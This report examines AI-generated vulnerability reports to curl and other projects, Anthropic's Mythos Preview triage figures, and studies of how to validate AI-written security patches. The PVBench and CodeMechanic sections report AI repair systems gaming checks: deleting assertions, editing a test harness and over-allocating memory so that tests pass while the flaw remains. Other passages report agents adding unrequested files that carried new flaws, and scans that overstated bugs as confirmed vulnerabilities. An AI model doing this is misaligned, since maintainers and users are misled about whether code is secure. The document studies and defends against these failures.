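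Curl began receiving good AI-assisted reports while bad ones were still coming in. In December, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, two of the week's six reports were slop, but AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. In his talk in early 2026, Stenberg estimated that the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30. He suspected that people were after the bounty, which paid $500 to $10,000, and curl ended it on 1 February.

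*High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the reports changed in March. Slop stopped being a problem, reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and the confirmed share rose to 15 to 16 percent. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*). Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published in November, gives the results for a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, a service that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs for open-source projects.

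| Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Real bugs, but not vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Six years to spring 2025 (520 reports) | 15% | 20% |
| Around the start of 2026 | 3–5%, Stenberg's estimate | Not given |
| Spring 2026 onwards | 15–16% in April | About 43%, average for 2026 before November |
| OSS-Scanner batch, November 2026 (45 reports) | 11% | 80% |

Stenberg wrote in his October slides that the slop rate had stayed low, and in the autumn he wrote that slop had been practically gone since spring. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than in the first six years of the bounty.

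Stenberg attributes the change to better tools, according to Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics publication. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Infosecurity Magazine that the change came in spring 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. But reports to curl improved in March, before Anthropic announced that model in April, so other tools probably explain at least the early improvement.

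Ending the bounty may have helped curl, but it can't be the whole explanation, because developers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Bad reports can also increase without a bounty. An audience member at Stenberg's talk said they had risen by 600 percent at a project that had never offered one.

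Other accounts from 2026 are less positive about the quality of reports. In May, Jarom Brown of GitHub, the code-hosting company, said that submissions showing no real security impact were inundating his team, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. GitHub also received reports without a proof of concept and attack scenarios that did not hold up when examined. Curl may have lost more of its careless reporters because it no longer pays them, or reporters may find it easier to test a program they can run at home than a company's online service. The published accounts do not show which explanation is right.

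In October the Linux Foundation published a survey of 234 people who write or maintain open-source software. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that maintainers of projects with over 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of incoming code changes were low quality or AI-generated. That category also includes good code written with AI. The survey doesn't contradict Stenberg, because it asked about proposed code changes, not vulnerability reports, and he notes in his slides that curl has seen the surge only in vulnerability reports.

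The curl project closed its security intake from 1 July to 3 August 2026. Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026), a company blog post, presents this as a fight against slop and gives a confirmed rate of under 5 percent. That rate matches Stenberg's estimate from the winter, but not the one he reported in April. But Stenberg's own account, which is the better source, attributes the pressure in May to too many good reports.

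Reports to other projects have increased too. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Infosecurity Magazine in August that they were receiving roughly 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from around 9. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote in May that duplicate reports had made the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable".

According to Stenberg's slides, each report takes hours to days of work. Better reports take longer, presumably because the team may be able to dismiss a fabricated one after a single text search, but has to decide whether a real bug affects security. Once the team has confirmed a vulnerability, the fix is usually quick, but someone also has to find out when the flaw entered the code and write a public advisory. If each report took eight hours, seven a week would take 56 hours, more than the 50 or so that Stenberg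 normally spends on all his curl work.

His slides also include an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and Stenberg's experience suggests it is too low for a project like curl.

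### How a report can be wrong

A report can invent a flaw, but it can also describe a real bug that doesn't help an attacker, or a flaw in code that an attacker can't reach. It can repeat something the maintainers already know, or rate a minor flaw as critical. A PoC is much more useful for catching some of these errors than others.

| What is wrong | What a working PoC settles |
|---|---|
| The flaw is invented | Almost everything, if the maintainer runs it on the real program |
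| The bug is real but has no security effect | Only that the bug exists |
| An attacker can't reach the flaw | The question of access, if the PoC starts from something an attacker controls |
| The report is a duplicate | Nothing by itself, though a maintainer can run it on a version with the earlier fix |
| The severity is wrong | The least harm the flaw can do under the test's conditions |

The most common error in reports to curl is now calling an ordinary bug a vulnerability. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's code and sent the project five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the security team accepted one, with low severity. Of the other four, three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug. In the OSS-Scanner batch, the team similarly agreed that 5 of the 45 findings were vulnerabilities,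 and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and 3 as no bug at all. The change proposed in the remaining finding would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

curl's figures show how little a PoC requirement can do about this. Suppose that of 100 reports, 15 describe vulnerabilities, 43 describe other bugs and 42 describe neither, which is roughly what curl's figures for 2026 imply. If a PoC requirement removed all 42 of the last group and none of the others, 58 reports would remain, and only about a quarter of those would describe vulnerabilities.

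Maintainers have to make that last distinction themselves, which isn't always easy. In April, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, described confirming a vulnerability and then withdrawing the confirmation because the problem was just a bug. By November curl had also raised its requirements for classing a bug as a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11 percent for OSS-Scanner is not strictly comparable with the 15 to 16 percent in April.

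Reachability is especially difficult to judge for a library like curl. Stenberg describes AI systems that combine curl's options in strange sequences until something unexpected happens. The PoC works, but probably either no real application combines the options that way, or the fault occurs every time, so any developer writing such an application would notice it immediately. The project can't ignore the doubtful cases, because if it refuses to issue a CVE for an actual vulnerability, a reporter can appeal and someone else may issue one.

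Duplicates are becoming more common because many people run the same tools on the same code. A maintainer can test whether two reports share a cause by fixing the first flaw and then running the second report's PoC. If the crash disappears, the two reports probably describe the same flaw.

A duplicate may still be useful as a warning. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, has seen the same flaw reported several days in a row. Maintainers usually keep a vulnerability secret until they have a fix, but he argues that this is pointless for flaws found by widely available tools, since someone else can publish the same flaw the next day. An attacker can presumably find such flaws just as easily.

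Rating a vulnerability's severity takes judgement even when the proof of concept is excellent. In September 2026 Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in years, in which a malicious server could make curl use memory it had already freed and then run the server's code. The report came with a complete reproducible environment, and the curl team confirmed it within hours. But the attack works only if the victim uploads about 135 kilobytes to that server and the attacker correctly predicts how the victim's system arranges its memory. Stenberg thinks an attempt would most likely cause a crash. The team rated the flaw high rather than critical.

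### The triage of Claude Mythos Preview's findings

Anthropic publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities its models find in open-source software. Six outside security firms try to reproduce some of the models' candidate findings, assess their severity and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other candidates to maintainers without this review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026), and the May figures come from another version of the same page (Anthropic, 2026) and from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*.

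| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 (8%) | 6,376 (17%) |
| Judged valid, of those reviewed | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched, of all those reported | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

The firms did not review a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes findings of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 candidates, or 27 percent, as high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these and judged 90.6 percent valid. Anthropic reviewed a small number of them, so the counts may not match exactly, but they suggest that more than nine in ten of the reviewed findings came from the high and critical group. Of the nearly 17,000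 candidates that the model rated lower, reviewers had checked perhaps 150. The 90.8 percent figure is therefore good evidence about findings the model rated high or critical, but weak evidence about the rest.

Anthropic's true positives include real bugs that someone had already reported, as well as bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix because they fall outside the project's threat model or affect code that isn't typically reachable. By this looser standard, 41 of the 45 findings (91 percent) in the OSS-Scanner batch for curl identified a real problem, but only 11 percent were vulnerabilities by curl's own standard. The two measures can therefore be far apart, though one batch from a heavily tested project can't show what the stricter rate is elsewhere.

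By Anthropic's figures, the model and the outside firms gave the same severity rating to 88.0 percent of 1,868 findings in November, and their ratings were within one level of each other for 97.9 percent. The model's ratings were least reliable for the findings it called critical. The firms agreed on 170 of those 302 findings, or 56 percent, and rated the rest lower.

The way findings were selected probably inflates the overall agreement too. The comparison covers only reviewed findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and serious findings get priority. In the November comparison, the firms chose high or critical for 96 percent of the findings that the model had rated at either level. In May, reviewers confirmed one of those levels for only 62.4 percent of all the high- or critical-rated findings they assessed. The model's ratings may have improved since then, but the November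 comparison also leaves out findings that turned out to be false and many that Anthropic has not chosen to report.

Press accounts based on vendors' analyses contain several mistakes about these numbers. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*, which draws on a study by the company Tuskira, describes all 1,596 vulnerabilities reported by May as verified, but by Anthropic's count, 1,129 of them had gone to maintainers without outside review. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, which uses figures compiled by the company Echo, gives the number of projects scanned as 281. Anthropic says it scanned more than 1,000, and 281 is the number that had received reports. The article also treats the other 21,119 candidates as unseen by anyone outside Anthropic, although maintainers had received the 1,129 unreviewed reports.

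Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact than the number of true positives, though a slower one. Only a small share of the reported bugs were patched, but the other reports were not necessarily wrong, since a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. curl's developers also fix ordinary bugs from these reports, so a patch does not prove that the bug was a vulnerability.

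### Rules for submitters

Maintainers have tried to make reporters do more of the checking. Stenberg asked reporters whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. Banned reporters could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little, but not enough.

GitHub now requires a working PoC showing concrete security impact. It also closes reports in categories it lists as ineligible, which may damage the reporter's standing on HackerOne. A PoC rule is the best defence against invented reports, but only if someone runs the PoC, because the fabricated HTTP/3 report included one. The rule is also less of a burden now, since Stenberg says that making a reproducer used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes a prompt or two.

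The rule wrongly excludes real flaws that are hard to demonstrate, such as rare race conditions and weaknesses that need special equipment, as well as reports from people who notice a dangerous line of code but don't know how to exploit it. A maintainer could reduce both losses by allowing a report without a PoC if it names the exact code and explains why a test isn't practical. Checking that the code exists takes seconds. A list of ineligible categories adds another risk, because an unusually serious flaw may belong to a category that is normally harmless.

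Ending a bounty removes the reward for sending many bad reports and hoping that one pays. It may also drive away people who find vulnerabilities for a living. Stenberg expected the most valued reporters to stay, and curl's record number of confirmed vulnerabilities suggests that it still gets plenty of good reports. But AI tools improved at about the same time, which may partly explain the record, and nobody can count the flaws that skilled people chose not to look for. Programmes that keep their bounties may lose skilled people too. Shubham Shah, an established security researcher, said he couldn't see himself continuing to send original research to certain programmes because they fail to distinguish him from people with no credibility.

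Another proposal, from Tobias Heldt of the security company XOR, is that reporters pay a deposit before anyone reviews their work. This would discourage mass submissions, but also people who can't afford the deposit. If curl returned the money only for confirmed vulnerabilities, then at the confirmation rate Stenberg gave in April, about five in six reporters would have lost it, including many who had found real bugs.

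Torvalds asks people who find bugs with AI to read the documentation and write a patch too. A good patch saves the maintainer work and shows that the reporter understands the code. But requiring a patch is a weaker filter than it seems, because an AI system can write a patch as easily as a report, and the maintainer then has two things to check. Some of the patches OSS-Scanner suggested were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through a long report and write the fix. A strict patch rule would also shut out people who can find a flaw but don't know the project well enough to fix it. For a serious vulnerability, the maintainers would much rather have a report without a patch than no report at all.

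curl's five-week pause in the summer excluded good and bad reports alike. If Tong's report had arrived on 2 July instead of in September, the team might not have read it for a month. Since 26 October the project has taken a less drastic approach, asking people to submit low- and medium-severity reports publicly so that others can help assess them and check the fixes. Only high and critical ones stay private. Attackers can read the public reports too, and Stenberg accepts that this gives them slightly longer to exploit flaws that curl has not yet fixed.

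## Testing a patch against the exploit and the project's own tests

A working PoC also helps check a patch. In the standard check, a maintainer applies the patch, builds the program, and runs the PoC and the project's existing tests. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *PATCHEVAL*, call running both the gold standard for validating patches. They consider it more reliable than two methods that don't run the program. Software can score how closely a patch resembles the developers' fix, but a patch may look almost identical to that fix and still leave the flaw open. An AI judge can read the patch, but superficial similarities often mislead such judges.

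Although a patch that passes the standard check may still be wrong, the check rejects many bad patches. Wei and colleagues tested AI systems on 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python programs, and the best system repaired only 53 (23 percent).

### What each step can detect

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The patch applies | Changes to lines that don't exist in this version | Any mistake in how the program behaves |
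| The program builds | Syntax errors, undefined names, wrong types | Mistakes that are valid code |
| The PoC no longer triggers the flaw | A patch that leaves the known route open | Other routes to the flaw, and fixes that work by removing a feature |
| The existing tests pass | Damage to behaviour that a test checks | Damage to anything else |

Applying and building a patch takes little effort and rules out many of the worst patches. For example, the patch in the fabricated HTTP/3 report to curl could not be applied. Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues (2026) report in *CodeMechanic* that 89 percent of their repair system's errors were compilation failures.

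The maintainer should run the PoC with the same sanitizer, harness and settings as before the patch. Otherwise the crash may disappear because the setup changed. It also helps to run the project's tests on the unpatched program first, since some may already fail. Another useful check is whether any test runs the changed lines. If none does, passing tests are no evidence that the new code works. Even a test that runs those lines may not check their results.

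The existing tests also don't cover the input the patch is meant to handle. The program crashed on the PoC before the patch, so no passing test could have specified the correct result for it. The standard check therefore shows that the program no longer crashes on the PoC, but not that it handles that input correctly.

Researchers studied this problem long before language models wrote patches. Earlier repair tools generated many candidate changes and kept one that passed the tests. In 2015 Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard examined how many of these patches were correct. The same year, Smith, Barr, Le Goues and Brun wrote about overfitting, in which a patch passes the tests without producing the behavior they were meant to check.

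### A plausible patch to PHP

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in PHP, a programming language for websites. PHP's `range` function returns a list of values between two endpoints. The bug made PHP crash on the call `range(9.9, '0')`, where the first endpoint is a number and the second is text containing a digit. PHP's documentation allows this mix, so the function should convert the text to a number and count down from 9.9.

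The function has separate code for text endpoints, such as a range from 'a' to 'f'. To decide whether both endpoints were text, it added the numeric codes that PHP uses for their types and checked whether the total was at least that for two pieces of text. The total for this pair was high enough even though one endpoint was the number 9.9, so the function treated 9.9 as text and crashed.

The developers' patch sends mixed endpoints to the code for numbers, so the call returns 9.9, 8.9 and so on down to 0.9. An AI system's patch still sends them to the code for text, but makes that code raise an error unless both endpoints are text. This also stops the crash, and PHP's earlier tests still pass, so the standard check accepts the patch. But any website that makes this valid call gets an error instead of a list.

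The developers' PoC+ test makes the same call and compares the output with the expected list. With the AI patch, PHP instead prints an error that the first argument must be a valid string, so the test fails.

### How PoC+ tests check the result

Yu and colleagues sort PoC+ tests into three categories. One is output checking, which 11 of the 20 projects they studied use. It suits programs that read a file and print something. For example, a test for Exiv2, which reads the information stored in photographs and videos, supplies a malformed 225-byte video file. The test passes only if the program prints a message that it found no Exif data and exits with code 253.

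Intermediate checking suits libraries, where the PoC is a short program that calls several functions in turn. In a test for HDF5, a library for storing scientific data, the developers added a check after each call. The call that used to crash must now return the library's failure code.

Self-checking works well for interpreters, which are programs that run other programs, because the PoC is already a script and developers can put the checks inside it. One PoC crashed Python with the call `sys.remote_exec(0, None)`. The corresponding test checks that this call raises a type error, and also tries a second invalid argument that was not in the PoC.

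Developers typically write such a test by applying their fix, running the PoC and recording what the program does. PHP and four of the other projects have scripts for this. The method is quick, but the test describes the behaviour of one fix, so it may misjudge a different one.

### PVBench's results

Yu and colleagues built PVBench to measure how often the standard check accepts wrong patches. The benchmark covers 209 past vulnerabilities in 20 open-source C and C++ projects. Each case has a PoC, the project's functional tests and at least one PoC+ test written by the project's developers. The team left out fixes that also added features, because their PoC+ tests might check for behavior the old program never had.

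Yu and colleagues ran three AI repair systems, each with two models, and gave every combination five attempts at each vulnerability. That makes 1,045 attempts per combination and 6,270 in total.

| System and model | Passed the standard check | Also passed the PoC+ test | Share of passing patches that failed the PoC+ test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 873 | 523 | 40.1% |
| PatchAgent, GPT-4.1 | 798 | 465 | 41.7% |
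| San2Patch, Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 217 | 49.8% |
| San2Patch, GPT-4.1 | 396 | 205 | 48.2% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 303 | 205 | 32.3% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4.1 | 150 | 87 | 42.0% |
| All | 2,952 | 1,702 | 42.3% |

Of the 2,952 patches that passed the standard check, 1,250 failed the PoC+ tests, a false discovery rate of 42.3 percent. The team then manually compared each of the remaining 1,702 patches with the developers' fix. They counted a patch as equivalent if it changed the same function, used the same logic without side effects, and needed no more time or memory.

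| Patches that passed the standard check | Number | Share of the 2,952 |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the developers' fix | 1,266 | 42.9% |
| Works, but the code is less clearly right | 208 | 7.0% |
| Works, but uses more time or memory | 56 | 1.9% |
| Passes the PoC+ test by circumventing a check | 172 | 5.8% |
| Fails the PoC+ test | 1,250 | 42.3% |

Of the plausible patches, 57.7 percent passed the PoC+ test, and 74.4 percent of those were equivalent to the developers' fix. About 43 percent of the plausible patches therefore matched the developers' fix. This is a lower bound on the share of correct patches, because a good fix can differ from theirs. Adding the 264 patches that work but are slower or less clear brings the share to 52 percent, so by the team's standards nearly half of the patches that passed the standard check were wrong.

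The 172 circumventions show that a PoC+ test can accept bad patches too. In some, the AI systems deleted an assertion, which is a check that stops the program if an assumption is false, or changed a variable just before it so that the check would pass. For some out-of-bounds errors, they reserved far more memory than the program needed instead of correcting the faulty calculation, so a larger input might still cause the same overflow.

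The failures were concentrated in certain vulnerabilities. For 59 of the 209, every patch that passed the standard check failed the PoC+ test, whichever system and model had written it. A maintainer would have gained nothing in those cases by asking for more patches and picking the most common one. For another 65, every patch that passed the standard check also passed the PoC+ test.

Null pointer errors, in which a program tries to use an object that isn't there, were among the types with high false discovery rates. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because these errors have a standard fix. A model can add a check for the missing object where the program crashed, without working out why the object was missing.

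Both models date from spring 2025, and newer ones probably write a larger share of correct patches, which would lower the false discovery rate even if the check stayed the same. But a higher pass rate doesn't always make the passing patches more trustworthy. With PatchAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 passed the standard check on 83.5 percent of attempts and GPT-4.1 on 76.4 percent, yet almost the same share of each model's passing patches then failed the PoC+ test.

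### Whether a patch that fails a PoC+ test is wrong

A PoC+ test may fail a secure patch because the developers chose a different way to handle the bad input. For example, an older PHP bug crashed the program when someone asked `range` for an impossibly large list. In the Linux distribution Debian's copy of PHP 8.2, the PHP developers' test for that bug, *range_bug70239_0.phpt*, requires the message "Invalid range supplied: start=0 end=inf". The same test in Debian's copy of PHP 8.4 requires a message saying that the second argument must be a finite number. Both versions reject the request safely, but each would fail the other's test. An AI system that has never seen the test has little chance of guessing the exact words.

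Many PVBench tests compare output in the same way, although this bug is not one of Yu and colleagues' published examples. Some of the 59 vulnerabilities with no successful patch may therefore have tests that are too strict. The team's analysis of the 1,250 failures gives some idea of how widely this objection applies.

| Reason for failure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification violation: the right function, but the change breaks documented or established behaviour | 680 | 54.4% |
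| Incorrect root cause: the patch changes a different function from the developers' fix | 515 | 41.2% |
| Poor code practice | 55 | 4.4% |

The objection is weakest when a patch violates the specification. The PHP patch may leave no security hole, but it is still incorrect because it rejects input that the documentation allows.

It is stronger for the 515 patches that changed a different function, because a fix's location does not by itself determine whether it works. One example is in Python's `ast` module, which represents a program as a tree of objects. Each type of object must have a list of its parts. The PoC deletes that list and then creates an object, which crashes Python. The AI patch added a check to the general-purpose function where the crash happened. The developers changed the code that creates the object, so it no longer treats the list as optional. Both patches stop this crash,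 but the AI patch still allows Python to start creating an object without its list, and any other code that relies on the list might fail.

One of the examples of poor code practice may be the most dangerous of all the examples. LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, had an addition that could exceed the largest number it could store. The AI patch did the addition and then checked whether the result had become smaller. In C++ the outcome of such an overflow is undefined, so a compiler may assume that it never happens and delete the check. The patch could then work in a test build and fail in a release build with different settings.

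Even if the objection is right and all 570 patches in the last two groups are acceptable, the specification violations and circumventions leave 852 wrong patches, or 29 percent of those that passed the standard check. That is much lower than 48 percent, but still too high for a maintainer to accept patches without further checks. Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,250 patches leave the program open to attack, so their results are better evidence about whether a patch is fit to merge than about whether it fixes the vulnerability.

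### Before the developers' fix exists

When a maintainer needs to check the first patch for a new vulnerability, there is usually no PoC+ test to run, because developers write these tests along with the fix. Yu and colleagues present them mainly as a way to evaluate repair systems, and leave to future work how to write them without a known fix.

A maintainer can still get part of the benefit by deciding what the program should do with the PoC before reading the patch. For the PHP bug, this only requires knowing that `range` accepts a number and a quoted digit. The maintainer can then write a test that expects the correct list, and the AI patch will fail it. If the documentation doesn't specify the behavior, the test should require only what is clearly necessary, such as an error with any message.

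An AI system could write this test too, but if it also wrote the patch, it may repeat the same mistake. For example, if its patch wrongly makes `range` reject mixed endpoints, its test may require an error. The maintainer therefore still has to read the test, but it is much easier to judge whether one call should return ten numbers than to judge a change to PHP's source code.

### Patches tested only against the exploit

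Some projects have no useful tests, so a checker can only run the PoC. Zheng and colleagues examined how well this works on 101 out-of-bounds memory errors from ARVO, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities found by OSS-Fuzz. They compared PatchAgent and San2Patch with their own system, CodeMechanic, running all three on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Each system had five attempts per vulnerability. The team then read every patch that stopped the PoC from triggering the sanitizer error.

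| System | Stopped the error on the PoC | Broke intended behaviour | Equivalent to the developers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMechanic | 51 | 17 (33%) | 17 (33%) |
| PatchAgent | 36 | 13 (36%) | 5 (14%) |
| San2Patch | 45 | 28 (62%) | 4 (9%) |
| All | 132 | 58 (44%) | 26 (20%) |

The equivalent patches include some with harmless extra checks. The remaining 48 patches block the reported memory error without breaking normal use, but do less than the developers' fix. Some leave related problems unfixed, and 10 of those from PatchAgent and San2Patch may silently discard or cut off malformed input. Zheng and colleagues count all 48 as correct, a looser standard than removing the vulnerability on every input. They also graded their own system's work, so an outside audit would be useful.

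In one patch from the study, for a flaw in a video decoder, PatchAgent changed how the harness allocated memory and left the decoder itself unchanged. The PoC stopped working, but the decoder was as vulnerable as before. The project's tests might not have caught this, since they don't necessarily use the harness. A checker can catch it by restoring the original harness before running the PoC.

CodeMechanic avoids such changes by making only one kind of patch. It finds the line that reads or writes outside a block of memory and adds a check just before it that ends the program if the address is out of range. This is a temporary measure because an attacker can still make the program stop, but they should no longer be able to use the error to take over the program. A reviewer also has much less to read than with an unrestricted patch.

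The guard can still be wrong, because the model has to infer where the block begins and ends. In one case the guard was supposed to check that item `i` lay inside a block starting at `s`, but the model set the end of the permitted range at `s + i`. That is the address of the item itself, so the guard ends the program whenever execution reaches that line, even on valid input. The PoC no longer causes a memory error, so the patch passes. An ordinary test that reached the line would have exposed the mistake.

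In another case, CodeMechanic copied a memory address from the debugger into the guard. The address was right for that run, but the program may place its data elsewhere the next time it runs, and the guard can then miss the overflow. Running the PoC again with a different memory layout might reveal this, but a reviewer who sees the fixed address can reject the patch straight away.

### Patches tested only for function

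Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, studied the opposite case, in which a checker runs functional tests but no exploit. They gave 150 Python tasks to AI agents built with seven frameworks, all using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In 65 tasks the agent had to repair a real vulnerability, and in the other 85 it had to write a secure version of insecure code. Of the 1,050 runs, 1,030 produced valid output.

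The team first tested the code for syntax errors and ran the available functional checks. They then used Bandit, which looks for known insecure patterns in Python code, and a scoring system that looked for risky combinations, such as user input in a program that also runs system commands. These methods flagged 252 outputs that had passed the functional checks. The team read all 252 and confirmed 170 as silent failures, meaning code that appears to work but is insecure. In 39 of these, the agent had attempted a relevant defence but left a plausible way around it.

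| What went wrong | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent left out a necessary protection | 82 (48%) | It kept a dangerous function call |
| The agent added a new flaw | 52 (31%) | It wrote a password or secret key into the code |
| The agent's protection was too weak | 36 (21%) | It checked a file path as plain text, which an attacker can get around |

In one task, a program built a system command from outside input, so an attacker could add commands of their own. The agent renamed some variables and limited the input's length but left the dangerous call in place. The tests used only harmless input, and they passed.

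A PoC that injected a command would probably have caught this, and PoCs should catch many of the other missing protections too. They are less reliable against weak protections, because a PoC may use the one attack that the new defence blocks. They would catch few of the 52 new flaws, since a PoC tests only for the original flaw. Frameworks that divide work among several agents were more prone to adding flaws, which made up 41 of their 115 failures, compared with 11 of 55 for single agents. Two of these frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, also produced unrequested configuration files and other material, which contained some of the new flaws. A maintainer can reduce this risk by rejecting any file that the fix doesn't need.

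Using several frameworks provided little independent checking. In 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced failures with the same type of vulnerability, and these cases account for 107 of the 170 failures. The frameworks shared a model and nearly identical instructions, so we can't tell from the study whether the model or the instructions caused the agreement.

The 170 failures don't show how often AI repairs fail in general, because Bai and colleagues chose many of the tasks expecting them to reveal particular kinds of failure, and more recent models may behave differently. The count also omits any flaw that both Bandit and the scoring system missed. About a third of the outputs they flagged (82 of 252) were false alarms, which a person had to identify by reading the code.

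## Searching for inputs that still break a patched program

The signed-number patch to the photograph reader stops the original PoC, but a file with a length byte of 200 still overruns the program's memory. To catch an incomplete fix like this, a checker has to find a second input that the patch's writer didn't consider.

| Form | What the patch blocks | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling code | An overflow in the function that copies the camera's name | The same overflow in the function that copies the lens's name |
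| Another encoding | A web request that contains `../` | The same characters written as `%2e%2e%2f` |
| Another entry point | Malformed photographs that a user opens | The same photographs when the program makes thumbnails |
| A denylist with gaps | Every command on a list of dangerous ones | A dangerous command missing from the list |

### Two fixes for one flaw

People write incomplete fixes too. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*, describe one in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. The library added each file name in an archive to the target directory's path and wrote the file there, without checking where the resulting path led. In a path, `..` means the directory one level up, so the library would write a file named `../escape.txt` outside the target directory.

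In 2016 the developers added a check that rejected any file whose full path did not begin with the path of the intended directory. This stopped `../escape.txt` and longer chains of `../`. But the check compared the two paths as plain text. If the intended directory was `/tmp/x/target`, a file named `../target_EVIL/f` would end up at `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`. The check accepted this path because it begins with `/tmp/x/target`, even though `target_EVIL` is a different directory.

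More than nine years later, the developers replaced the check. The new one converts both paths to a standard form and requires the file's path to begin with the directory's path followed by a slash. `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` does not begin with `/tmp/x/target/`, so the library rejects it. The developers had understood the flaw in 2016 and put the check in the right place, but they left out the slash after the directory's path.

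### How often human fixes are incomplete

*VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists three more cases, all in popular Python software. The fix for CVE-2020-1747 in PyYAML, which reads configuration files, left a gap that still let attackers run code and was recorded as CVE-2020-14343. Incomplete fixes also led to CVE-2021-25289 in the image library Pillow and CVE-2024-27351 in the web framework Django.

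Two studies give a minimum for how often patches are incomplete. Wang and colleagues had AI agents try to reproduce the 1,507 old vulnerabilities in CyberGym, and the agents also exposed 18 incomplete human patches, or about 1.2 percent (another count in the same paper is 17). The true share is probably higher, because the agents were trying to trigger the original flaw, not get around the patch. Iranmanesh and colleagues studied 101 vulnerabilities and found 14 gaps in official fixes that developers later closed, in one case nine and a half years after the first fix. Their count leaves out gaps that are still open.

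The failure rate of human patches is therefore uncertain, but it isn't zero. A fair evaluation of AI patches would compare them with human patches for the same vulnerabilities and check both equally thoroughly.

### Fuzzing the patch

The usual automatic way to look for a second input is fuzzing. A fuzzer needs starting inputs, called seeds, and the PoC is an obvious choice because it already gets past the program's early checks and reaches the code that the patch changed. The fuzzer makes variants of it by flipping bits, changing numbers, and deleting or repeating parts. It runs each variant on the patched program, compiled with a sanitizer, and saves any that cause an error. A fuzzer that put random values in the photograph reader's length byte would pick one from 128 to 255 about half the time, so it would find the signed-number mistake almost at once.

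Most modern fuzzers are "greybox", meaning they record which parts of the code each input reaches. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it as another seed. An undirected fuzzer explores the whole program this way. A directed fuzzer favours inputs that get closer to particular lines, such as those the patch changed. Directed fuzzing is better at finding another route to the same faulty line, while undirected fuzzing is more likely to reach sibling code elsewhere, so a maintainer should run both if there is time.

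If the fuzzer finds a crash, the maintainer runs that input on the unpatched program too. The same error in both versions suggests an incomplete fix, though it may be an unrelated old bug if it occurs in a different place from the bug being patched. A crash only in the patched version suggests the patch added a flaw. AutoPatchBench (Meta, 2025), a benchmark for AI patches to bugs found by fuzzers, includes fuzzing among its checks.

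A sanitizer would not have detected plexus-utils writing a file to the wrong directory, so a tester fuzzing that patch would have to check after each run that nothing outside the intended directory had changed.

Fuzzing can also be slow. Wang and colleagues cite a study of OSS-Fuzz projects in which fuzzers took a median of 324 days to reveal a vulnerability. A fuzzer that starts from a PoC has much less to search, but a night of fuzzing that finds nothing is still weak evidence about code far from the PoC's path.

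### What a clean run establishes

Suppose each input the fuzzer generates has the same probability p of making the patched program fail, independently of the others. The chance that n inputs in a row all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a patched program completes 600,000 runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure probability per run is 3 ÷ 600,000, or 5 in a million. If the true probability were higher, 600,000 runs without a failure would happen less than one time in 20. At 1,000 runs a second, the test takes ten minutes. Lowering the bound to 5 in ten million takes ten times as long.

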